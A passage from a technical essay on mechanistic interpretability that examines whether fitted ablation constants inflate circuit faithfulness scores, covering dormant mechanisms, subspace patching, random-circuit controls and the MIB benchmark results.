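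Distance from natural activations mostly couldn't distinguish successes that used the wrong mechanism, through a hidden pathway, from genuine ones. Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by how often it ranked a hidden-pathway success as more unnatural than a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across models and types of pathway, so the hidden-pathway successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the genuine mechanism often needs a larger one. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with scores from 0.28 to 0.82 over both tasks.

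So measuring how far Li and Janson's constants lie from natural activations wouldn't establish whether they cause abnormal effects. Liu and Chen had more success with a test of downstream neurons. It reruns the model while holding each later neuron to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored from 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges.

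The test did much worse when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unnatural, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Another version, which first moved the later activations toward nearby natural combinations, did better on some models and tasks but was still near chance on others. Some unnatural combinations do have abnormal effects, and these are the hardest to detect, so it is harder to dismiss such combinations as unimportant because they are unavoidable.

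Liu and Chen also checked models without planted pathways. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. This is only partly reassuring, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that used unnatural combinations in the planted models, so it would have missed most cases of that kind. They didn't test ablation constants, but their approach might be adapted to circuits by fitting the constants, holding the remaining neurons to their normal ranges, and measuring how much Δ rises.

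### Alternatives that stay closer to natural activations

Resampling guarantees natural values for single components, but those values can still conflict with the intact parts of the network.

Statisticians avoid such conflicts by using conditional resampling on input features, drawing a feature's replacement from cases where all the other features have their current values. But inside a network, a replacement that fits everything else would remove almost nothing.

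A looser version matches only some properties of the prompt, such as its sentence template. Counterfactual ablation does roughly this on IOI. Matching more properties between the two prompts reduces conflicts but leaves more information in place.

Li and Janson's circuit results suggest that resampling does more damage when the random prompt has less in common with the current one. Greater-Than has a single sentence template, so even a random prompt shares most of its words with the current one. IOI has many templates, and two random prompts may differ at nearly every position. For the circuits that the search found on Greater-Than, the loss under resampling was 1.7 times the loss under mean ablation (0.056 against 0.033). On IOI, it was 6.7 times as high (1.779 against 0.264). The tasks differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if conflicting information caused much of the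 damage from resampling.

Another approach lets an optimizer choose the intervention but penalizes it for moving activations away from the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues trained DAS with a loss term that pulls each altered activation toward the average of natural activations that encode the same information. In a small artificial task, the distance between altered and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the intervention still produced the intended answer more than 99% of the time. They caution that a smaller distance reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

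Liu and Chen applied a penalty to later activity instead. They tested it on GPT-2 small with planted pathways that are detectable in individual neurons. On the pronoun task, at least 98.5% of ordinary DAS's successful interventions relied mainly on those pathways. With the penalty, that share fell below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. They haven't tested the penalty on any other model, and it didn't work when they also prevented DAS from using the model's genuine mechanism. Fewer interventions then succeeded, but nearly all the successful ones still used the planted pathways. One could add a similar penalty when fitting ablation constants. The constants would no longer give the minimum loss, but a circuit that did well with them would be more convincing.

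The most direct comparison would restrict the constant to activations that the component has produced. By the reasoning behind the minimality theorem, the resample gap is the average of the gaps from using each of these activations as the constant, so one or more of them must do at least as well as resampling. An experimenter could try a few thousand and keep the best. For a circuit, one could take all the replacements from a single prompt and choose the prompt that gives the lowest Δ. This would still be a total ablation, since the choice is the same for every test prompt.

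Comparing the best natural constant with the fitted one would show how much optimal ablation gains by using unnatural values. The gain is large in the earlier two-valued example, where both natural values give a gap of 0.88 and the fitted constant gives 0.37. It might be much smaller in a real network, where there are thousands of activations to choose from. In that case, one could use natural constants and lose little of the improvement.

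## How fitted constants can inflate a circuit's score

A fitted constant can lower a circuit's loss by doing less damage than a mean or a random activation, which is what Li and Janson intend. It can also lower the loss by doing part of the circuit's job, which makes the circuit look more faithful than it is. The constant might supply answers that are common across the task, steer the network as a small fine-tune would, activate a normally inactive mechanism, or overfit to the prompts.

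A better score doesn't always mean a better circuit, whichever replacement values are used. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports running four search methods 30 times per task and comparing circuits of the same size from the same method. The worse circuit sometimes had the better faithfulness score, and how often this happened depended on the ablation.

### Supplying the common answer

In the earlier two-valued example, a component's value of +1 or −1 determined whether the network gave "Mary" or "John" a probability of 0.9, and the optimal constant left a gap of 0.37 nats. Suppose the value is now +1 on 95% of the prompts instead of half, but the network itself is unchanged.

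With a constant in place, the best the network can do is give every prompt the average of the full network's predictions. That average puts 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.86, on "Mary". Some constant between −0.5 and 0 should produce it, because the probability of "Mary" rises from 0.5 to 0.99 over that range. The gap is then

0.95 × 0.007 + 0.05 × 1.460 ≈ 0.08

Nearly all of this comes from the "John" prompts, each of which has a loss of 1.46. Removing the component still ruins the predictions on those prompts, but the prompts are too rare to affect the average much. A search that penalizes circuit size might therefore leave the component out, even though the network relies on it completely to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

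Optimal ablation's value of 0.08 is still the right answer to Li and Janson's question. If 95% of the answers are "Mary", a component that identifies the answer improves the average prediction less than it would if the answers were balanced. The gap under resampling would also fall, from 0.88 to 0.17. But a small average gap doesn't prove that the component does little. Researchers can avoid this misreading by balancing the answers in the dataset or by reporting the gap separately for each kind of prompt.

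IOI is fairly safe from this problem because the names change from prompt to prompt, so no constant can make the right name more likely every time. Greater-Than is more vulnerable. An end year of 99 is later than almost any start year, so a constant that made the network always answer "99" would score close to 100% on Hanna and colleagues' measure, compared with 81.7% for GPT-2 small. The KL loss wouldn't favour such an extreme constant, because GPT-2 small spreads its probability over many years, but it would favour constants that make late years more likely on every prompt.

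### Steering the network

Li and Janson suggest that fitting could resemble fine-tuning if there are too many constants for the data. Researchers already train steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to the residual stream and can be the same for every input. Replacing a component's output with a fitted constant likewise adds the same vector to the residual stream for every input.

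In a small circuit, a late layer's input is almost entirely constants, which add up to a single vector. The next layer receives that vector plus any constants from the late layer itself. The fitted constants therefore act much like one trained vector per layer.

Vectors like these can have large effects. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training only layer-wise vectors matched the mathematical performance of full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The experiments covered a narrow range of training settings, and the paper acknowledges that other tasks might need more than vectors can provide.

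This is indirect evidence about circuits, because those vectors steered an intact model, with all its abilities available, whereas ablation constants can steer only what remains in the circuit. The paper interprets its result as amplification of reasoning skills the model already had. According to *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers widely regard steering vectors as strengthening existing computations rather than adding new mechanisms.

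Li and Janson respond similarly to the fine-tuning worry, arguing that optimal ablation strictly reduces the computation available to the model because it only replaces components with constants and adds no new transformations. This rules out an important kind of inflation, in which the constants supply information about the prompt. A constant is the same for every prompt, so anything in the prediction that depends on the prompt must have come through the circuit's own edges. If those edges carry nothing about the names, no choice of constants will make the circuit pick the right name reliably.

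But constants can change how the remaining parts process information. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, s − 3), where s is 0 or 1, so it always outputs 0. If a constant adds 3 to its input, the unit outputs s, which it never did before, even though the network has no new parts. Li and Janson avoided fitting one constant per edge partly because they suspected that it could increase what the network can compute. If so, the claim that constants only remove computation needs some qualification.

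The training objective also affects how much a fitted intervention can inflate a result. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that intervening on a direction learned with DAS often changed the output more than copying the whole activation did. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on one direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did.

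Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 1 and one direction has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2. Swapping only that direction leaves out this opposing effect, so training that rewards a larger effect selects directions whose effect the network would normally cancel. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the excess at the last state mostly disappeared across fourteen models.

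Li and Janson's KL loss also has a target, the full network's predictions, so it doesn't reward this kind of excess. But a circuit can score just as well by matching those predictions through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

### Waking a dormant mechanism

Suppose a network computes

output = s + max(0, s + c − 3)

where s is 0 or 1 depending on the prompt, and c comes from another component that always outputs 0. The network has two routes from s to the output. The direct route passes s on unchanged. The other goes through a unit that normally stays at 0, because s + c never gets above 3.

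Someone now claims that the unit is the circuit. To test this, an experimenter replaces the direct route's contribution with 0 and fits a constant for c. The optimizer can set c to 3.

| s | c | Direct route | Unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, full network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, full network | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, claimed circuit | 3 | replaced by 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, claimed circuit | 3 | replaced by 0 | 1 | 1 |

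The claimed circuit matches the network perfectly, although the network never uses it. Zero, mean, resample and counterfactual ablation would all leave c at 0, because the component always outputs 0. The unit would then stay inactive, so the circuit would give the same output for both values of s.

Each route alone has a loss of zero, so a search would choose between them based on the size penalty. Here it would select the direct route, which is shorter. If the genuine mechanism needed more edges than the dormant one, the search would select the wrong circuit.

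The optimizer might not find c = 3 in practice. Li and Janson start each constant at its mean, which is 0 for c. The unit is off there for both values of s and stays off until c exceeds 2, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. This obstacle can't be relied on in GPT-2 small, whose units respond more smoothly and whose constants have thousands of numbers to adjust.

Liu and Chen's planted pathways show that an optimizer can be good at finding such mechanisms when they exist. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were detectable in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on them.

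Liu and Chen's evidence from unmodified models is mixed. When DAS couldn't use the genuine direction, none of its 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement did. Liu and Chen treat those successes only as candidates for the wrong mechanism. DAS also transfers information from another prompt, which a constant can't do, so the percentages don't measure how often ablation constants would cause the same problem.

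Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation "may elicit mechanisms that were not previously used" for a task, especially if several paths lead to the same conclusion. They think a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a sufficiently complex task, because such redundancy would waste capacity.

This is a reasonable argument against complete spare copies of a complicated mechanism, but it is weaker against components that are inactive on one task and useful on others. A head that copies names in other kinds of text wastes no capacity by being inactive on IOI sentences, and a constant might activate it there. The argument also applies least to simple tasks such as IOI and Greater-Than, and IOI has known redundancy in its backup heads.

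Another standard test, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls completeness, would expose the false circuit in the example. Ablating only the circuit should lower performance about as much as ablating the whole model. The silent unit fails this test because the output is still s after we ablate only that unit, while the direct route passes because ablating it makes the output constant. The test is harder to interpret in real networks, where backup heads can keep performance up even after we remove a genuine mechanism.

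### The dispute over subspace patching

A similar dispute arose over patching a single direction of an activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the expected answer by activating a dormant pathway. They call a direction dormant if patching in its natural values hardly affects the output but patching in some other value would affect it substantially.

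In their smallest example, a network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the middle number plus the last. The output is therefore x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the middle one is dormant because it is always 0.

Suppose x is 1 and we patch in activations from a run where x is 5, but only along the direction that combines the first and middle numbers equally. The first number differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch spreads this difference over both numbers, adding 2 to each. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the same output as changing x to 5, but it does so through the middle number, which the network never uses.

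Makelov and colleagues found something similar on IOI. They used DAS to learn a direction in the MLP block of GPT-2 small's layer 8 that appeared to encode which of the two names comes first. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, whereas patching the block's entire hidden activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

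A direction in the residual stream at the same layer reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse its sign on average, and by 127.5% after the same removal. Further experiments supported this direction as a genuine representation of the names' positions, so the paper didn't conclude that learned directions are always misleading.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the removal test also rejects good explanations. In the three-number network, the last number is clearly the one that carries x. But if we treat it as a direction and remove the part that the output weights ignore, patching along the remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct explanation would be classed as an illusion. Wu and colleagues add that natural activations often vary in directions that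 later weights ignore, which they see as a fact about how networks represent information.

They also consider the IOI evidence weak, because the MLP direction changed which name the model preferred on at most 4.2% of prompts. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this standard is too strict because several components contribute to the same signal in IOI, so one that moves the logit difference by about half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

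The objection to the removal test seems right, but the comparison with the whole block doesn't depend on that test. If Tanyel and Ayvaz's addition rule holds roughly here, the rest of the block's activation must have an opposing effect of about 55 percentage points, since 46.7 − 55 is about −8. The direction has its large effect only because the patch leaves the rest unchanged. Whether we call this an illusion or a discovery about the network, it doesn't show that the block contributes that much to the normal prediction.

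The result doesn't carry over directly to optimal ablation. Patching brings in information from another prompt, so it can activate a dormant pathway even in a linear network like the one with three numbers. A constant brings in no such information, and in a linear network it only shifts the output by a fixed amount, so it can't make a dormant pathway carry a signal. Optimal ablation can do that only if later computation is nonlinear and the circuit's own edges supply the signal, as in the example with c = 3. This could still happen in transformers, which have nonlinear steps in every layer, but it requires more conditions than the subspace illusion does.

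### Random circuits as a test for overfitting

If fitted constants could produce the behaviour almost by themselves, they should also work for circuits chosen at random. Li and Janson tested this by keeping each edge with a fixed probability and deleting edges that led nowhere. They accepted circuits of 400 to 500 edges for IOI and 200 to 300 for Greater-Than, then compared them with circuits from their search. The table gives the IOI results. The share removed is calculated from the two losses, and the Z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the search's circuit beats the average random circuit.

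| Ablation | Random circuits, average loss | Search's circuit, loss | Share of loss removed | Standard deviation of random losses | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 | 93.5% | 0.024 | 100.6 |
| Counterfactual | 4.264 | 0.191 | 95.5% | 0.049 | 82.4 |
| Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 | 94.2% | 0.200 | 21.3 |
| Resample | 6.527 | 1.779 | 72.7% | 0.085 | 55.7 |

Under optimal ablation, random circuits still have more than 15 times the loss of the circuit found by the search. Li and Janson conclude that the method probably highlights existing specialized components rather than creating new mechanisms.

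Optimal ablation also has the largest Z-score, though they caution that differences between such large scores may not mean much. Its score is large because the standard deviation is about eight times smaller than under mean ablation. The difference in loss between random and chosen circuits is also smaller (2.55 compared with 4.27). By share of loss removed, optimal ablation separates good circuits from random ones slightly less well than mean or counterfactual ablation. On Greater-Than, the shares are 96.8% for optimal, 96.7% for mean, 97.3% for resample and 98.8% for counterfactual ablation.

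A rough calculation helps explain the random circuits' losses. GPT-2 small gives the right name 49% of the probability on average. Suppose the prompts use 100 equally common names and the remaining probability always goes to the same other words. The best prediction that ignores the prompt would then give each name 0.49%, for a loss of 0.49 × ln(100), or about 2.3.

The random circuits' loss of 2.723 is not far above this, so they probably pass on little or no information about the names. The constants seem to have given them roughly the right overall frequencies. The small standard deviation of their losses also makes sense, since circuits that pass on no information about a prompt should all have similar losses. Under mean ablation, the average loss of 4.529 is about twice what we would expect from missing information alone, which fits Li and Janson's argument that mean values supply false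 information.

The circuit found by the search has a loss far below 2.3, so it must pass on information about the names. This is good evidence against the idea that constants could produce the behaviour with almost any set of edges. But the circuit could still use that information in an unusual way, as the false circuit in the c = 3 example does.

To save computing time, Li and Janson fitted the constants in this test for 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000. They report that in a smaller check, further training tended not to lower the random circuits' losses much. The short training may also have disadvantaged the circuits found by the search. On Greater-Than, the search's circuit had a loss of 0.029 under optimal ablation and 0.021 under counterfactual ablation, although optimal ablation gave the lowest losses in the main experiments.

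The test is also easy to pass, because a random set of a few hundred edges is unlikely to include a complete path for the relevant information. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, every one of 75 circuits beat all 100 random edge sets of the same size, so the test did little to show which circuits were good.

Comparing with random circuits also doesn't control for selection. The search chooses among an enormous number of circuits while it fits the constants, so it can find edges that work unusually well with constants the network would never produce. Random circuits get fitted constants too, but their edges aren't selected to suit those constants. Li and Janson report that when they fitted the constants again, starting from the means, the loss of the search's circuit typically fell by more than half after the first batch. The random circuits showed no such drop. The search may have found a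 real mechanism that the means had been disrupting, or it may have found edges suited to artificial constants.

Success on one set of prompts may also hide effects that appear only on others. Grant and colleagues describe interventions that seem harmless in some contexts but prime a pathway that changes the model's behaviour in others, so they recommend testing in several contexts. A constant fitted to IOI sentences might similarly seem harmless on those sentences but change the model's behaviour on differently worded ones that call for the same choice between names.

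### Searching a network that never learned the task

A more demanding control would run the whole search on a network that lacks the mechanism. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, proposed such a control for probes, which test whether a model's representations contain some property. Their probe is a trained mask over the model's weights. They compare its accuracy on the trained model with its accuracy on copies in which they randomly reset either all the weights or all except the token embeddings. A good probe should do well on the trained model and badly on the reset copies.

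*Break It Down* (2023) applies the same idea to subnetworks. Earlier research had found that masks trained on random networks can have surprising properties, so the paper repeats its mask training on randomly initialized models. If the results were the same, they would be weak evidence of what the trained model had learned.

To adapt this control to optimal ablation, an experimenter would reset GPT-2 small's weights, then search for edges and constants that reproduce the trained model's predictions. The untrained network's own predictions would be a poor target because they contain no IOI behaviour, so a circuit could match them closely without doing the task. A loss near 0.176 would show that the search and the constants can create the behaviour.

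Even this test would be fairly easy to pass, because an untrained network has no useful heads for a constant to redirect. A harder version would use the trained network but keep the known Name Movers and their backups out of the circuit. If the search still found a small circuit with a low loss, we would have good reason to suspect that the circuit relies on a mechanism the network doesn't normally use for IOI.

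### Effects on the recovered fraction

The recovered fraction f depends on both the score of the circuit under test and the empty circuit's score, m(∅), and fitting can raise both. In the example where 95% of the answers are "Mary", an empty circuit with a fitted constant gives "Mary" a probability of 0.86 on every prompt. Its logit difference (right name minus wrong name) is 1.82 on the "Mary" prompts and −1.82 on the others. The average is 1.63, compared with 2.20 for the full network.

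Suppose a circuit has a logit difference of 1.50 with fixed replacement values and 2.00 with fitted ones, and the empty circuit scores 0 with the fixed values.

| Replacement values | m(C) | m(∅) | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for both circuits | 1.50 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Fitted for both circuits | 2.00 | 1.63 | 0.65 |
| Fitted for C, fixed for the empty circuit | 2.00 | 0 | 0.91 |

Fitting constants for both C and the empty circuit slightly lowers f, even though it brings C closer to the full network, because the empty circuit improves even more. Fitting constants only for C produces a much higher score, because the score then includes improvement that the constants could have produced without the circuit. The empty circuit should therefore get its own fitted constants.

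A high baseline also makes f less stable. If m(C) rose from 2.00 to 2.10, f would rise from 0.65 to 0.83 with the fitted baseline, but only from 0.91 to 0.96 with a baseline of 0. This should matter less on IOI, because the right and wrong names come from the same list. A constant therefore can't favour the right name on average, and the fitted baseline should stay near 0.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* provides an independent test with a separate empty-circuit baseline for each ablation. It covers IOI and Docstring, the Python documentation task mentioned earlier. It also measures how often a circuit makes the same mistake as the model on prompts the model gets wrong. EAP-IG in the table is a refinement of edge attribution patching.

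| Circuit | f, mean ablation | f, optimal ablation | Errors reproduced, mean | Errors reproduced, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, hand-found | 0.956 | 0.906 | 15.2% | 10.0% |
| IOI, ACDC | 1.167 | 0.869 | 11.8% | 8.1% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.985 | 41.7% | 44.0% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 0.971 | 11.4% | 15.2% |
| Docstring, hand-found | 1.017 | 0.998 | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Docstring, ACDC, 129 edges | 0.729 | 1.006 | 53.3% | 41.5% |
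| Docstring, ACDC, 52 edges | 0.990 | 0.898 | 37.2% | 39.1% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 0.651 | 1.043 | 69.4% | 60.0% |

Optimal ablation gave a lower f than mean ablation for six of the eight circuits. On IOI, it lowered two scores from well above 1 to just below 1. Fitting the constants therefore doesn't generally inflate f, at least when the empty circuit gets fitted constants too.

The two exceptions are the larger ACDC circuit and the EAP-IG circuit on Docstring. Their f rose from 0.729 to 1.006 and from 0.651 to 1.043. Their agreement with the model rose by 16 and 24 percentage points on prompts that the model gets right, but fell by 12 and 9 points on prompts that it gets wrong. We would expect this pattern if the constants steered the circuits toward right answers. However, the constants minimized the divergence from the model's full predictions, including its errors, so the objective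 did not directly reward right answers. Perhaps the constants restored the usual mechanism, and the errors depend on components that the circuits leave out.

The IOI results show that a circuit can score highly under either method despite missing parts. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on only 225 of 26,000 test prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time. Under optimal ablation, the hand-found circuit agrees with the model on nearly all the prompts the model gets right, but on only 10% of those it gets wrong. In a case study with mean ablation, adding 63 attention heads at particular token positions to this circuit raised the share of the model's errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by less than half a percentage point. The omitted heads evidently influence the model's choices on the prompts it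 gets wrong, but these are so rare that leaving the heads out barely affects an average score.

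## Testing circuits with replacement values they were not fitted to

If a search fits replacement constants and the test reuses them, a circuit can score well because its edges happen to suit those constants. One precaution is to find the circuit with one kind of replacement value and score it with another, so that the circuit isn't chosen to suit the values used in the test.

This cross-testing would detect the false circuit from the previous section, which matched the network only because the optimizer set c to 3. The circuit would no longer match under any of the older ablations, because they would leave c at 0.

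But a sound circuit can also do worse under new values. In the two-valued component example, the gap was 0.37 with the fitted constant and 1.98 with the mean, although the fitted constant only made the network's predictions less confident. A worse score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the same change worsens other circuits' scores.

### How MIB scores a search method

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests circuits found through optimal ablation with replacement values they were not fitted to. Search methods may use any replacement values to find circuits, but MIB scores every circuit with counterfactual ablation. Each test prompt has a fixed partner prompt, which supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit.

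The partner prompt is meant to push the model toward a different answer. The measure m in the recovered fraction f is the logit of the original prompt's answer minus the logit of the partner's answer. Suppose the partner exchanges the roles of the two names and the full network's difference on the original prompt is 3.5. The empty circuit behaves as the network does on the partner prompt, so its difference is about −3.5. A circuit that gives the two names equal logits then has an f of about 0.5, and one that favors the partner's answer as strongly as the empty circuit does has an f of 0. This test deliberately supplies a wrong answer, which Li and Janson choose constants to avoid.

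MIB measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, and draws a curve of f against size. It then computes two areas, where k is the share of edges kept and C_k is the circuit of that size:

circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f(C_k) dk

circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. A higher CPR is better, and it can exceed 1 if the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full network does. The best CMD is 0, which requires circuits of every size to match the network's average preference. If f were 2 at every size, the CPR would be 2 and the CMD would be 1.

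CMD is closer to what Li and Janson want from a circuit, since it penalizes doing better than the network as well as doing worse. Mueller and colleagues also compute CPR and CMD on different circuits. For CPR, they keep the edges with the highest importance scores, while for CMD they keep those with the largest absolute scores, which can include edges that work against the right answer.

Randomly chosen edges recover almost nothing until the circuit is the whole network, so the curve stays at 0 up to 50% of the edges and then rises in a straight line to 1. This gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. MIB's random circuits score close to these values.

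Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything with 5% or more would still have a CMD of about 0.03, among the better scores in the benchmark. Li and Janson emphasize circuits with between 1% and 3% of the edges, which have little effect on MIB's scores.

### Scores for circuits found with fitted vectors

Mueller and colleagues used their separately fitted vectors as replacement values in edge attribution patching. The table compares the resulting circuits with those the same search found using means or counterfactual activations. MCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, with the answer stated in the prompt. The last row is for a small model with a known circuit.

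| Model and task | Score | Random | Mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | CMD (lower is better) | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | CMD | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | CMD | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | CPR (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | CPR | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
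| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | CPR | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Known circuit, IOI | Edge ranking (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Counterfactual values gave the best circuits in five of the six comparisons on ordinary models. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because a search with counterfactual values is more like the test and isolates the difference between the paired prompts more precisely. They also say means and fitted vectors scored about the same. This is true of most rows, but fitted vectors had a much better CPR on GPT-2 small and about half the CMD on MCQA.

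The CMD of 0.30 on GPT-2 small is a bad result. If f stayed between 0 and 2 and every circuit with at least 20% of the edges matched the network, the CMD could not exceed about 0.15. So some circuits of that size probably still behaved quite differently from the network. Using means as the replacement values did equally badly, which suggests that fitting the values didn't cause the problem.

Attribution patching's crude estimate of each edge's effect is a likely contributor. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, all three kinds of replacement value gave a CMD between 0.15 and 0.18. When Mueller and colleagues kept the counterfactual values but used EAP-IG, which averages the slope over several points between the two prompts, the CMD fell to 0.02. They didn't combine EAP-IG with fitted vectors, so we don't know how much the fitted-vector circuits would have improved.

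MIB also tests Li and Janson's search algorithm, uniform gradient sampling, but with counterfactual values. Its CMD was 0.03 on IOI in both models and 0.20 on MCQA. MIB therefore tests Li and Janson's search and a version of their replacement values only separately.

A second, private test set uses names and objects that don't occur in the public data. The circuits found with fitted vectors had nearly the same CMDs there (0.31, 0.17 and 0.11), so they didn't depend on particular names. On MCQA, the counterfactual circuits' CMD rose to 0.12, so they lost their lead. But the private set doesn't test whether the vectors themselves overfit, because MIB uses them only to find the circuits.

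### A model with a known circuit

For the last row of the table, Mueller and colleagues trained a six-layer model to solve IOI with a circuit they specified in advance. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen edge inside the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

This score involves no replacement values, so searches that use counterfactual values can't gain from resembling the test. They score 0.73, below fitted vectors at 0.77 and means at 0.78, although they lead elsewhere in MIB. Part of that lead may therefore come from the similarity between search and test.

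The differences are small, though, and the comparison covers a single artificial model with four attention heads per layer. Oddly, measuring each edge's effect exactly, by patching one edge at a time, gave a ranking score of only 0.28, worse than random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have scored poorly because it used fewer prompts, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of changing many edges together. Their EAP-IG variant that averages slopes over intermediate activations scored highest, at 0.81, with counterfactual values.

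Fitted vectors thus did about as well as means at finding a known circuit, and nothing here suggests that they led the search to a wrong mechanism. As with Miller and colleagues' compiled models, a known circuit establishes which edges are correct only for the model and task its designers had in mind.

### The BlackboxNLP shared task

Later in 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a competition on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. None of the methods it describes used optimal ablation, and the scoring again used counterfactual activations.

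The best submissions did much better than attribution patching with fitted vectors. One averaged the edge scores from four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.95 for the fitted vectors. On MCQA in Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.04, compared with 0.11. Arad and colleagues present these figures as private-test results, but the rows for the older methods match MIB's public-test figures, so small differences between old and new methods may not be meaningful.

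Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, showed that much depends on the rule for turning scores into a circuit, a step that doesn't involve replacement values. They started with EAP-IG scores and changed only that rule. When they recomputed the scores on ten resampled versions of the training data, 9.1% of GPT-2 small's edges on IOI had positive scores in some versions and negative scores in others. One of their rules discards such edges.

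On validation prompts for IOI in Qwen-2.5, this rule raised the CPR from 2.26 to 2.62 but also raised the CMD from 0.025 to 0.285. The CMD increase is far larger than the differences between mean, fitted and counterfactual values on the same task and model. Nikankin and colleagues also used an exact optimizer to find the connected circuit with the highest total score. The resulting circuits had considerably higher totals but were hardly more faithful, which they take as a sign that the edge scores don't measure importance well. MIB's comparison of replacement values relies on such scores, so a poor result for fitted vectors may reflect the scoring method more than the vectors.

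### Interpreting a drop

MIB doesn't score the circuits with the fitted vectors, so its results don't show how much worse they perform when the replacement values change. Measuring that would require at least two circuits of the same size, tested with two kinds of replacement value. The Δ values in this table are invented.

| Circuit found with | Δ with fitted constants | Δ with counterfactual activations |
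|---|---|---|
| Fitted constants | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual activations | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Both circuits do worse with counterfactual activations than with the constants. The second circuit is only 0.05 worse, which gives a rough idea of how much harm the new values do by themselves. The first is 0.30 worse, so it depends much more on the constants. MIB reports only the equivalent of the right-hand column.

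Even this pattern wouldn't prove that the first circuit is wrong, because the replacement values change what the circuit has to do. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so a fitted constant can give later layers the signal that a name is repeated, while activations from a partner prompt with three different names signal that none is. A circuit without the heads that detect repetition might therefore do well with constants and badly with such partners. It could still correctly describe how the network chooses between two names once the repetition has been detected.

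A circuit found using partner prompts might also fail when tested with constants. Partner prompts keep the sentence template, so the search can leave out components that track sentence structure, and that information would be missing with constants in place. Mueller and colleagues make a similar point about IOI. If the partner prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to prefer the right name to a random name, which isn't the same as producing the right name.

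A large drop is therefore a reason to look for the edges responsible. If adding the repetition detectors restored the first circuit's score, the two tests would differ only in where the task begins. If only edges with no plausible role in the task restored the score, the constants had probably been compensating for something.

### Removing the circuit instead of everything else

The tests so far measure whether a circuit is sufficient when the rest of the network is removed. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) test whether the circuit is necessary by removing it and leaving the rest intact. They used six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, and five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters.

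For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A unit was either a whole component (an attention head or MLP block) or a single MLP neuron. A task's circuit then consisted of the units that appeared for at least half of its prompts. They measured three properties:

- reuse, the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit
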